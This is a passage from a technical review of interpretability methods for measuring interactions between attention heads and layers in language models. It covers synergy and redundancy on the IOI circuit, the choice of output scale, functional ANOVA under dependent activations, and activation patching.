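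But this limitation comes from having only a single score per pair, not from the scores being signed. The full list of subset interactions also consists of signed numbers, yet it determines every output, so anyone who has it can compute the unique, redundant and synergistic parts of every component. (If the parts refer to loss, $v$ has to be the loss.) The subset interactions can't be computed from the parts. For example, suppose that four heads in one model reduce the loss by 1/2 only when all four are intact, while four heads in another model form two separate pairs, each of which reduces the loss by 1/2 when both its members are intact. Every head in both models has the parts $(0, 0, \frac12)$, but the first model has one four-way interaction term and the second has two pair terms.

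The redundant part, $\pi_i - U_i$, can also mislead. It is large when other components can replace component $i$, but also when component $i$ does harm in some context, because its smallest gain, $U_i$, is then negative. This harm is at least visible in the three numbers, because they include $U_i$.

#### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied their method to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. They used mean ablation, and their loss was the negative logit difference averaged over 30 prompts. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, so they tested every subset on each of five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes on one processor.

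They report two numbers for each pair. The synergy is the largest positive value of $\Delta_{ij}$ in any context, and the redundancy is the size of the most negative value. They later extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit. The table gives averages over pairs of heads with the stated roles.

| Roles of the two heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
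|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

Among the ten heads, the strongest synergy (0.383) is between induction and S-inhibition heads, and the strongest redundancy (0.226) is between the duplicate-token head and the induction head. Both results are consistent with the circuit Wang and colleagues described, in which induction and duplicate-token heads are alternative sources of the signal that S-inhibition heads pass on.

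Other statements in the paper conflict with its numbers. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant and report that the prediction held. But among the ten heads, synergy exceeds redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads, and among the 26 heads, redundancy exceeds synergy only slightly. They also report that the strongest single pair, one induction head and one S-inhibition head, has a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. The average difference over the four such pairs is 0.380, and the largest value cannot be below the average.

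They present three heads, two of them name movers, as having almost no effect under ordinary activation patching but strong synergy. Their version of patching restores one head while the other heads under study remain ablated. A name mover would probably do little when restored without the S-inhibition heads that steer it, as in any AND-like pair tested by denoising. However, Wang and colleagues originally found the name movers by patching single heads.

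The third name mover has parts of −1.214, 1.368 and 0.038, so almost all of its redundant part comes from a context in which restoring the head makes the model worse. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to the head acting as a backup, though their table lists it as an ordinary name mover.

The synergy and redundancy scores are extremes over contexts. Each pair among ten heads has $2^8 = 256$ contexts, including many in which most of the circuit is ablated. A synergy of 0.383 means that the average pair reached this value in its most favourable context. The interaction in the intact model could be much smaller or have the opposite sign. Neither score can be negative, so a pair whose interaction fluctuates around zero gets positive values for both. Measurement error also tends to inflate a maximum.

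Extremes also tend to grow with the number of contexts. For each of the ten heads, the largest gain was higher in the 26-head analysis than in the 10-head one, rising from 1.508 to 3.373 for the induction head. Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, a search may only sample them. If it misses the most extreme contexts, it overestimates the smallest gain and underestimates the largest. Scores from searches of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

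An average over contexts avoids these problems and takes less compute to estimate, but it allows the cancellation seen in the majority vote. Aghilar and colleagues compared two ways of estimating it for the 45 pairs among the ten heads, using the same number of model runs. Measuring all four outputs used to compute $\Delta_{ij}$ in the same context, instead of drawing a separate context for each, reduced the variance of the estimate for every pair, by a median factor of 886.

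## Sums, products and the choice of output scale

The Ursell function and the subset interaction both compare what components do together with what they do separately. The Ursell function tests whether averages multiply, while the subset interaction tests whether effects add, which attribution requires them to do.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a change of output can turn one test into the other. Let $v$ be a positive output, and let $W_A = v(A)/v(\varnothing)$ be the factor by which restoring head A multiplies it, with $W_B$ and $W_{AB}$ defined in the same way. Then

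$$W_{AB} - W_A - W_B + 1 = (W_{AB} - W_AW_B) + (W_A - 1)(W_B - 1).$$

The left side is the subset interaction divided by $v(\varnothing)$, and it is zero if the effects add. The first bracket on the right has the form of a second-order Ursell function, and it is zero if the effects multiply. The remaining product is zero only if one of the heads does nothing on its own. If both heads have an effect, then, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, make the same point about risk factors for disease, and conclude that it is relatively uninteresting to report an interaction on some scale or other. (With three or more heads, taking logarithms no longer reproduces the Ursell function, as the gas with purely pairwise forces showed.)

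The generalised cumulant of MacLeod and colleagues also depends on the output scale when the components are statistically dependent. It is zero for an additive $f$, but an $f$ that is additive as a logit is generally not additive as a probability. With two yes/no activations, any change of scale that reverses the sign of the interaction $I$ also reverses the sign of the cumulant.

### One pair of heads on five scales

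Suppose a model has to choose between two names and gives the right one probability $p$. The log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, are 3 when two attention heads are both intact, and ablating either head lowers them by 2, whether or not the other has been ablated.

| Output | Both intact | One ablated | Both ablated | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Odds | 20.1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 15.0 |
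| Probability | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.24 |
| Log-probability | −0.05 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.74 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The effects of the two ablations add exactly in log-odds and multiply exactly in odds, since each ablation divides the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4. The probability falls by 0.22 when either head is ablated alone and by 0.68 when both are, which is 0.24 more than the two single drops combined. A researcher who recorded only probabilities would conclude that each head partly compensates for the loss of the other.

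The probabilities don't multiply either. If they did, each ablation would multiply the probability by 0.731/0.953, or 0.767, and ablating both heads would leave 0.561 instead of 0.269. Taking the logarithm of the probability therefore doesn't remove the interaction.

The result also depends on how easy the prompt is. For the same two heads on a prompt where the log-odds start at 1, the probabilities are 0.731, 0.269 and 0.047. The joint drop is 0.24 less than the sum of the single drops, so the pair now looks AND-like. On a prompt where the log-odds start at 2, the probabilities are 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119, and the interaction is exactly zero.

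### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simulation of 1,000 observations in which $\log y$ is the sum of two variables plus noise. The interaction between the variables is significant in a regression on $y$ but not in one on $\log y$.

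Smoking and asbestos are the usual example with real data. In figures that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. The joint increase is 2.99 percentage points more than the sum of the separate increases, but the joint risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. Here the decision being made determines which scale to use. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, but someone comparing risk ratios would start with non-smokers' homes.

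Some interactions remain under every increasing change of scale. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considers memory experiments that measure the probability of a correct response, whose relation to memory strength is unknown. If we assume only that the relation is increasing, we can interpret only crossover interactions. In a crossover, such as XOR, the effect of one factor changes direction depending on the other. Suppose restoring head A raises the output when B is ablated and lowers it when B is intact. An increasing function preserves the order of any two outputs, so the effect of A still reverses on every such scale, whereas additivity would require the two changes to be equal.

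AND and OR are borderline cases. In the AND-like example near the start, the output was 4 with both heads intact and 0 otherwise. Restoring one head alone has exactly zero effect, so no increasing rescaling of the output can make the pair additive. But if each head alone gave 0.1 instead of 0, a scale that maps 0, 0.1 and 4 to 0, 1 and 2 would make the pair additive. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, put such cases in a separate category because an experiment can hardly establish that an effect is exactly zero, especially near a floor or ceiling. They classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found four that were clearly nonremovable.

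This test requires only the order of the outputs. Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, worked out which orders imply an interaction between mutations. Of the 24 possible orders of four outputs, 16 imply an interaction. In the other eight, the highest and lowest outputs come from settings that differ in both components, such as when the output is highest with both heads intact and lowest with both ablated.

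Three components give eight outputs, which can be ranked in 40,320 orders. Of these, 16,128 force a three-way interaction. To check an order, a researcher lists the outputs from highest to lowest and writes *e* for each one with an even number of intact components and *o* for each one with an odd number. The order forces an interaction if, counting from the left, the number of one letter never falls below the number of the other, as in *eoeeooeo*. In this example, each *e* can be paired with an *o* further down, so the *e* outputs have the larger total on every increasing scale. The three-way term is the difference between the two totals, up to sign, so it cannot be zero.

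The earlier example with two interchangeable heads and a third that triples their effect passes a version of this test. On a scale $g$, its three-way term of −2 becomes $g(1) - g(3)$, which is negative for every increasing $g$. The example is still borderline because this result depends on exact ties between several outputs.

Berrington de González and Cox point out that counting only nonremovable interactions as real would discard many important ones. They also warn against adopting a scale that nobody can interpret just because the effects add on it. Interpretability researchers are better placed than Loftus was, because they know the softmax formula and can record the logits, but they still have to decide which question they are asking.

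### What each output measure distorts

**Logit difference.** *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the logit difference equals the log-odds between the two chosen answers. It has no upper or lower limit and suits questions about how the model chooses between those answers, but it can rise either because the right answer gains or because the wrong one loses. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will also raise the logit difference. They advise checking the two answers separately.

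**Log-probability.** The log-probability of "Mary" is its logit minus a normaliser, which is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{\text{logit}}$ over every token in the vocabulary. The normaliser is the same for all answers, so it cancels in a logit difference, but it remains in a log-probability and combines the logits non-additively.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) consider a head that raises the logits of all names. As an example with invented numbers, suppose head A adds 5 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John", and head B adds 3 to "Mary" only. With both heads ablated, the two names and the 100 other tokens all have logit 0.

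| Output | Both intact | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds of "Mary" against all other tokens | 2.48 | −0.52 | −1.62 | −4.62 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.08 | −0.98 | −1.80 | −4.62 | −1.9 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The heads' effects on the logits are additive, but they look redundant when measured in log-probability and synergistic when measured in probability. The logit difference also gives head A no credit, which is right for explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but wrong for explaining why it produces "Mary" rather than some other word.

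Log-probability saturates as well. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), an answer's probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, which changes its log-probability by only 0.01 but its log-odds by 9.2. The paper therefore uses the log-odds of one answer against everything else. The log-odds in the table are additive only because head B does not change the other tokens' logits. If B also lowered the logit of "John", the log-odds would show an interaction.

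**Loss.** A language model's loss is usually the negative log-probability of the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. It has the same normaliser and saturation as the log-probability, but every interaction has the opposite sign. (Aghilar and colleagues used "loss" to mean a negative logit difference, which has neither problem.) Loss suits questions about how much components matter for predicting text in general, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

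Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so effects that add in loss multiply in perplexity. Suppose two ablations each raise the loss by 0.69, whether or not the other is in place. A perplexity of 10 becomes 20 after either ablation and 40 after both, so the joint rise is 30, while the two single rises sum to 20. Butler and colleagues use perplexity for some tasks and a logit for others, which makes the sizes of their interactions hard to compare across tasks.

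**Probability** is the natural measure of how often a model would give an answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) adds that probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and help separate changes specific to the answer from changes to the whole vocabulary. Their drawback is that they are bounded at 0 and 1.

Zhang and Nanda measured how the floor at zero probability affects patching results on the IOI task. When they swapped the repeated name for the other one, the original right answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their detection threshold. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability was 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detectable, although both were still detectable using the logit difference.

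Measuring effects in probability instead of logit difference can also change the ranking of components. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching MLP layers at the last token of a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", with the effect of patching them at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by adding noise to the subject, patching at the last token had 1.74 times the effect of patching at the middle tokens in probability, but only 0.77 times the effect in logit difference.

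They also restored several adjacent MLP layers at once and compared the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect on probability, the peak joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the peak summed effect. The nonlinearity of the probability scale could produce such an excess by itself. For example, if two layers each add 2 to log-odds that start at −5, their joint effect on the probability is 3.2 times the sum of their separate effects. But scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an excess of at least 20% was typical across the measures and corruption methods they tried.

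**Accuracy.** On a single prompt, accuracy is 1 if the right answer comes first and 0 otherwise. In the five-scale example, the pair of heads looked like a perfect OR. On the prompt where the log-odds start at 1, the pair would look like a perfect AND, and on one where they start at 5, neither head would seem to matter. No rescaling of accuracy can remove these interactions, because it only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. The heads' effects on the logits are still additive on all of these prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures better for confirming a finished hypothesis than for searching for one. Accuracy is a reasonable choice when the aim is to prune heads without losing correct answers.

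### Checking an interaction on a second scale

VanderWeele and Knol recommend evaluating interactions on both an additive and a multiplicative scale. For a language model, this requires no extra runs. If a researcher saves the logits of the right and wrong answers, the normaliser and the highest logit from every ablated run, they can compute all five measures afterwards. They have to convert each prompt's results before averaging, because an average probability does not determine the average log-odds. They can then report whether each interaction has the same sign on both scales and whether the same pairs are strongest on both.

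If an interaction is positive on one increasing function of the output and negative on another, it is removable, because some weighted average of the two functions must make it zero. Finding the same sign on both scales is weaker evidence that the interaction is not removable, since the sign could still differ on a third. The order of the outputs is a better test of whether such a scale exists.

When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated two MLP layers in GPT-2 small, as described earlier, the joint loss in logit difference was larger than the sum of the separate losses. In odds, the separate losses are 31% and 40%, and the joint loss is 67%, which is less than the sum. (This conversion treats averages over prompts as if they came from a single prompt.) The interaction changes sign between the two scales, so it is removable.

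The redundancy among the eleven name movers and backups is more robust to the change from logits to odds. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the single drops in logit difference summed to 0.67, and the joint drop was about twice that. A drop of $d$ in the logit difference removes a fraction $1 - e^{-d}$ of the odds, which is never more than $d$. The joint drop therefore removes 73% of the odds, while the single losses sum to at most 67%. The joint loss is still larger, but by a much smaller margin than in logits.

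## When components' activations are statistically dependent

Every component of a language model computes its output from the same prompt, either directly or through earlier components. If a prompt is in French or repeats a name, many heads respond to it. Their activations therefore vary together across prompts, even if none of them takes another's output as input, and their joint Ursell functions are generally nonzero.

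In an earlier example, three heads copied one signal exactly, but a looser shared influence has the same effect. Suppose that 20% of prompts are computer code and the rest are prose. Three heads each have an average activation 1 higher on code than on prose, and their activations are independent within each type of prompt. The covariance of any two heads over all the prompts is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the third-order Ursell function is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.096$. Within the code prompts or the prose prompts alone, both are zero. In general, if activations are independent within each group of prompts, their Ursell function over the whole set equals the Ursell function obtained by replacing each activation with its group average.

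A nonzero Ursell function therefore does not show that the heads compute anything jointly. Sorting the prompts by type removes one source of dependence, but prompts differ in many other ways, and fixing every property would leave only a single prompt.

### Covariance that passes for interaction

Let the model's output be $x + y$, the sum of two heads' activations. Each activation averages zero and has variance 1 across prompts, and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of the output is

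$$1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.6,$$

whereas independent heads would give 2. Anyone who compared the variance of the joint output with the sum of the two separate variances would find an excess of 1.6 and might take it for synergy. Yet the heads add exactly on every prompt, so $I = 0$. The excess arises because variance is an average of squares, and $(x+y)^2$ contains the product $2xy$ although $x + y$ does not.

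The same two heads look redundant under a different measure, the share of the output's variance that each head's activation predicts. Given the first head's activation $x$, the second head's activation is $0.8x$ on average, so the best prediction of the output is $1.8x$. This prediction has variance 3.24, or 90% of the total. The second head alone also predicts 90%, but the two together predict 100%, far less than the 180% sum of their separate shares.

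Weak correlations matter too when there are many heads. If the contribution of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a variance of 1, and every pair of contributions had a correlation of 0.1, their sum would have a variance of about 2,203. The heads' own variances would make up 6.5% of it, and covariances the rest.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) is the standard way to divide a function's variance among its inputs and their interactions. It writes the output as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on:

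$$f(X) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots$$

For independent inputs, Wassily Hoeffding gave the terms in 1948. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state his formula as

$$f_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, E[f \mid X_T],$$

where $E[f \mid X_T]$ is the average output given the activations of the components in $T$. This is the subset interaction again, with $v(T)$ equal to that average. For two components the pair term is $f_{12} = f - E[f \mid X_1] - E[f \mid X_2] + E[f]$.

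When the activations are independent, the terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero. With two components, averaging $f_{12}$ over the second activation while keeping the first fixed gives $E[f \mid X_1] - E[f \mid X_1] - E[f] + E[f] = 0$, so $f_{12}$ is uncorrelated with every function of the first activation and, by symmetry, with every function of the second. The two single terms are uncorrelated because the activations are independent. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the terms' variances. For the AND of two independent fair bits, the output's variance is 3/16, with 1/16 from each bit's own term and 1/16 from the pair term.

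None of this carries over to dependent components. Take the output $x + y$ again, with correlation 0.8. The conditional averages are $1.8x$ and $1.8y$, so Hoeffding's formula gives

$$f_{12} = x + y - 1.8x - 1.8y = -0.8(x+y).$$

The formula gives a function that only adds a pair term with a variance of 2.3, or 64% of the output's variance. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) constructs a decomposition that also covers dependent inputs. It proves that Hoeffding's formula reproduces the terms of this decomposition for every function only when the inputs are mutually independent. The terms are also all orthogonal to one another only when the inputs are mutually independent.

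### When the data cannot identify an interaction

Now let the output be the product $xy$, where both activations follow a standard normal distribution. At correlation 0, knowing either activation alone does not change the expected output, so the pair (interaction) term accounts for all of the output's variance.

At correlation 1, $y$ equals $x$ on every prompt, so $xy$, $x^2$ and $y^2$ are always equal. A model that multiplies two heads would produce the same data as a model that squares one head and ignores the other, and collecting more prompts would not distinguish them.

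The two models differ under ablation. Setting the second head to zero removes the output of the model that multiplies and leaves the other unchanged. But no prompt produces a state in which the first head is active and the second is at zero. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to put them in such a state artificially, and then decide how much their behaviour there matters.

### Resampling independently or conditionally

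One way to remove the dependence is independent resampling, in which an ablated head receives its activation from an unrelated prompt, regardless of the intact heads' activations. Generalised cumulants rely on the same kind of sampling. When the output is $x + y$, it averages $x$ with only the first head intact and $y$ with only the second, so the pair term is correctly zero.

Pairing activations independently means running the model on combinations it rarely or never produces. If two heads have standard normal activations with correlation 0.8, the activations differ by more than 2 on about 0.16% of real prompts, but in about 16% of independent pairings. The model's behaviour on these pairings may have little to do with how it handles real prompts, yet it counts fully towards the measured interaction.

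Aghilar and colleagues replace missing inputs with independent draws and accept that the choice of replacement distribution defines what they measure. In their tests on small networks, switching between uniform and resampled replacements changed the unique, redundant and synergistic parts by 0.02 to 0.11 on average and did not change the rankings. This is limited reassurance, because the two kinds of replacement are nearly the same for independent fair bits, as in their XOR example.

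Conditional resampling uses only combinations of activations that occur naturally. It draws the replacement from prompts on which the intact heads have their current activations, so that $v(S) = E[f \mid X_S]$. But it gives credit to components the model doesn't use. Suppose the output is just $x$, the first head's activation, and the second head's activation has correlation 0.8 with $x$ but no effect on anything. On a prompt where both activations are 1, the output averages 0 with neither head intact, 1 with only the first, 0.8 with only the second, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are 0.6 for the first head and 0.4 for the second, although removing the second from the model would change nothing. At correlation 1, each head would receive half the credit.

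Valuing the second head is right if the goal is to predict the output by watching that head, say to monitor a deployed model, but wrong if the goal is to learn how the model computes its answer. Chastaing et al. (2011), in *Generalized ANOVA Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, describe earlier work by Xu and Gertner that splits an input's share of the variance into a correlated and an uncorrelated part. The split exposes inputs that seem to matter only because they correlate with others, but Xu and Gertner covered only linear models.

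Conditional resampling is also hard to do in a language model. A head's output is a vector with dozens of entries or more, so a researcher will almost never find a second prompt that produces the same vector. The researcher can either accept approximate matches or train a separate model of which activations occur together, and both choices add errors.

### ANOVA for dependent inputs

Generalised functional ANOVA keeps additive effects out of the interaction terms without leaving the natural distribution. It goes back to Charles Stone's work in 1994, and Giles Hooker recast it in 2007 as an optimisation problem. Hooker's version chooses the terms whose sum best fits the output on the natural distribution, provided that each term is uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own variables. The pair term $f_{12}$ must therefore be uncorrelated with anything computed from $x$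 alone or from $y$ alone, but $f_1$ and $f_2$ may correlate with each other.

With correlation 0.8, the methods give the following pair terms.

| Output | Independent resampling | Conditional resampling | Generalised ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 0 | $-0.8(x+y)$ | 0 |
| $x$ | 0 | $-0.8y$ | 0 |
| $xy$ | $xy$ | $xy - 0.8(x^2+y^2) + 0.8$ | $xy - 0.49(x^2+y^2) + 0.18$ |

Generalised ANOVA assigns no interaction to an additive output and no credit to an unused head. Its drawback, shown in the last row, is that it assigns part of the product $xy$ to single terms when the activations are correlated. For standard normal activations with correlation $\rho$, these terms are $a(x^2-1)$ and $a(y^2-1)$ with $a = \rho/(1+\rho^2)$, and the pair term is the remainder.

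| Correlation | Variance of $xy$ | Variance of the pair term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.02 | 1.1% |

The model multiplies two activations in every row, and only the prompts differ. The interaction share correctly shrinks as the heads' activations become more correlated, because the two squares then reproduce the product more closely. But a researcher who took "1.1% interaction" to describe how the model computes its output would badly mispredict the effect of ablating one head.

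For two heads that are either on or off, the same effect has an exact formula. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, build the decomposition from functions that take the value plus or minus one, divided by the probability of the combination. For a pair of bits the sign is plus when they agree and minus when they differ. Averaging multiplies each combination by its probability, which cancels the division, so the plus and minus signs also cancel for any fixed value of either bit. That is the orthogonality the method requires. Solving for the pair term shows that its variance is

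$$\frac{I^2}{1/P(0,0) + 1/P(0,1) + 1/P(1,0) + 1/P(1,1)},$$

where $I$ is the interaction from the two-head table. The pair term is zero only if $I$ is, so dependence cannot create an interaction, but it can make one look tiny. For AND with independent fair bits, the formula gives 1/16, a third of the variance. If the bits agree on 98% of prompts, it gives 0.005, or 2% of the variance. The generalised covariance goes the other way, from 0 to 0.24.

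The variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance either. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide each term's share into a structural part, which is its own variance, and a correlative part, which is its covariance with the other terms and can be negative. For $x + y$ with correlation 0.8, each head has a structural part of 1 and a correlative part of 0.8, giving a total of 3.6. They also define a "pure interaction effect", which is the share a term would have if the inputs were independent, rescaled to the actual variance. For $xy$ with correlation 0.8, this is the full 1.64, while the structural part is 0.08. The pure interaction effect comes closer to describing how the model combines its components, but it again requires evaluating the model on independent combinations of inputs.

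#### When the terms are unique

Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists and is unique under two conditions. First, no group of inputs may be an exact function of another group, unless one group contains the other. Second, the dependence must not be degenerate, which they express through a matrix of the largest possible partial correlations between groups. Two normal activations meet both conditions if their correlation is strictly between −1 and 1. At correlation 1 the first condition fails, which is the case where $xy$ and $x^2$ are indistinguishable.

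Attention heads can completely fail the condition for a unique decomposition. A head's full output usually differs between any two prompts, so on a finite set of prompts it determines which prompt was given, and therefore the activation of every other head. Each head's activation is then an exact function of any other head's. The decomposition could be unique only if researchers summarised the heads coarsely, for example as on or off.

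Ferrere and colleagues' result still requires every combination of values to occur. If two on/off heads always agree, a constant plus a function of the first head fits the data as well as a constant plus a function of the second. They suggest preferring the simplest description, with as few high-order terms as possible. This convention is sensible for summarising data, but it can't serve as evidence that a model does not multiply, since following it would give a single-head description of $xy$ whenever $x = y$. For continuous inputs, their result similarly requires the probability density to stay above some positive minimum across a whole box of values.

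The terms are also hard to compute. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls computing them in practice "a difficult and open problem" and notes that closed formulas exist for independent inputs but not, in general, for dependent ones. It uses the TreeHFD algorithm, which estimates the terms with ensembles of decision trees. For categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues can solve for all the terms exactly up to about 10,000 combinations, enough for 13 on/off heads. With many more inputs, they guarantee only the single-input terms and one remainder that contains all the interactions.

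### How far ablated activations stray from natural ones

Most experiments on language models use some form of patching instead of these calculations, so it matters how unnatural the patched states are and whether they mislead researchers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, first give a geometric argument. Suppose the natural values of two coordinates fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough patches, the same happens for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes, which contains every combination of the coordinates' natural values.

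They then tested three common methods on real models: adding the average difference in activations between two classes, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that learns features), and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which directions in the activations carry a chosen variable, then swaps the values along those directions between inputs. All three methods produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples are from one another.

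Moving an activation away from its natural values is harmless to most claims if later layers ignore the direction of the move. Grant and colleagues call the divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a tiny network gives class A inputs a score of 0.25 or 0.5 and class B inputs a score of 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B input raises its score to 0.5. That score comes entirely from a hidden unit that no natural input of either class activates, so it is not evidence that the patch isolated what makes an input belong to class A.

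They also reduced the divergence directly by training the search to produce patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended values. In a synthetic test, this cut the distance between patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. They note that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for studying models that score other models' answers, automates the distinction. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for natural spread and correlations, and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Both cut-offs are questionable. In $d$ dimensions, the squared distance of natural activations averages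 $d$, so a typical natural activation in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small is about 28 from the average and would be flagged. The cut-off for effect size gives a large genuine effect the same label as a spurious one.

#### Do the conclusions change?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations identifies misleading patches. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching them off after a patch showed whether the patch had depended on them. Across about 1.4 million interventions, distance was a poor indicator of misleading patches. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the two nearest-neighbour measures typically placed patches that succeeded through a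 planted pathway closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded for the right reason. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's choice, while patches that succeed for the right reason often need a larger change.

Methods that search for an effective patch were especially prone to this. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task ran mainly through the planted pathways, unless those pathways kept every neuron within its natural range. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

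They then looked at the original models, where nobody knows which patches mislead. They reran each successful patch while forcing later neurons to stay within the ranges they have on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. For standard methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity in any model or task, including IOI. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such activity when they barred DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the main direction of variation.

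The 0.8% is reassuring for simple patching, but it is weak evidence about resampling several heads independently, because Liu and Chen replaced the activation at one token position, not a set of heads. They also ran the check on the planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of misleading successes when individual neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unnatural. Independent resampling resembles the second case, since it leaves each head's own activation natural but makes the combination unnatural.

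Rankings of components are less stable than the success of single patches. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a patched component and the rest of the model is at most the product of how far the patch moves the component, how far the change of prompt moves the rest, and a measure of how curved the later computation is. If interactions were negligible, noising and denoising would rank heads in the same order. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the replacement prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. These results don't distinguish ordinary interactions from the effects of unnatural states, since both can grow with these distances.

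Using replacement prompts close to the original reduces both problems, but it also hides more of the components that respond alike to both prompts.

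## When components read one another's output

Earlier heads add to the residual stream that later heads read, so ablating an early head changes the input of everything after it. This is causal dependence, which, unlike statistical dependence, requires one head's output to affect another's. Causal dependence can make a chain of heads look like an interaction even if every head is linear.

Suppose head A outputs 2, and a later head B reads that output, doubles it and writes 4 to the logit difference. A does not write to the logit difference directly. Ablating A leaves B with nothing to double, so ablating either head lowers the logit difference by 4. Ablating both also lowers it by 4, so $I = 4$, as for the AND-like pair near the start.

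### Direct, indirect and total effects

The interaction disappears if B keeps its original output while A is ablated, because A then has no effect at all. The result therefore depends on whether later components recompute. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) distinguishes three effects of a head on this basis. To measure the total effect, a researcher replaces the head's output and lets every later component recompute. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the model unaltered and swaps in the replacement only in the final residual stream. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher replaces the output during the run, so that later components respond, then restores the original output in the final residual stream.

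The final residual stream is a sum, so its total change is the direct change plus the indirect change. The same holds for the logits if the last LayerNorm's divisor stays fixed.

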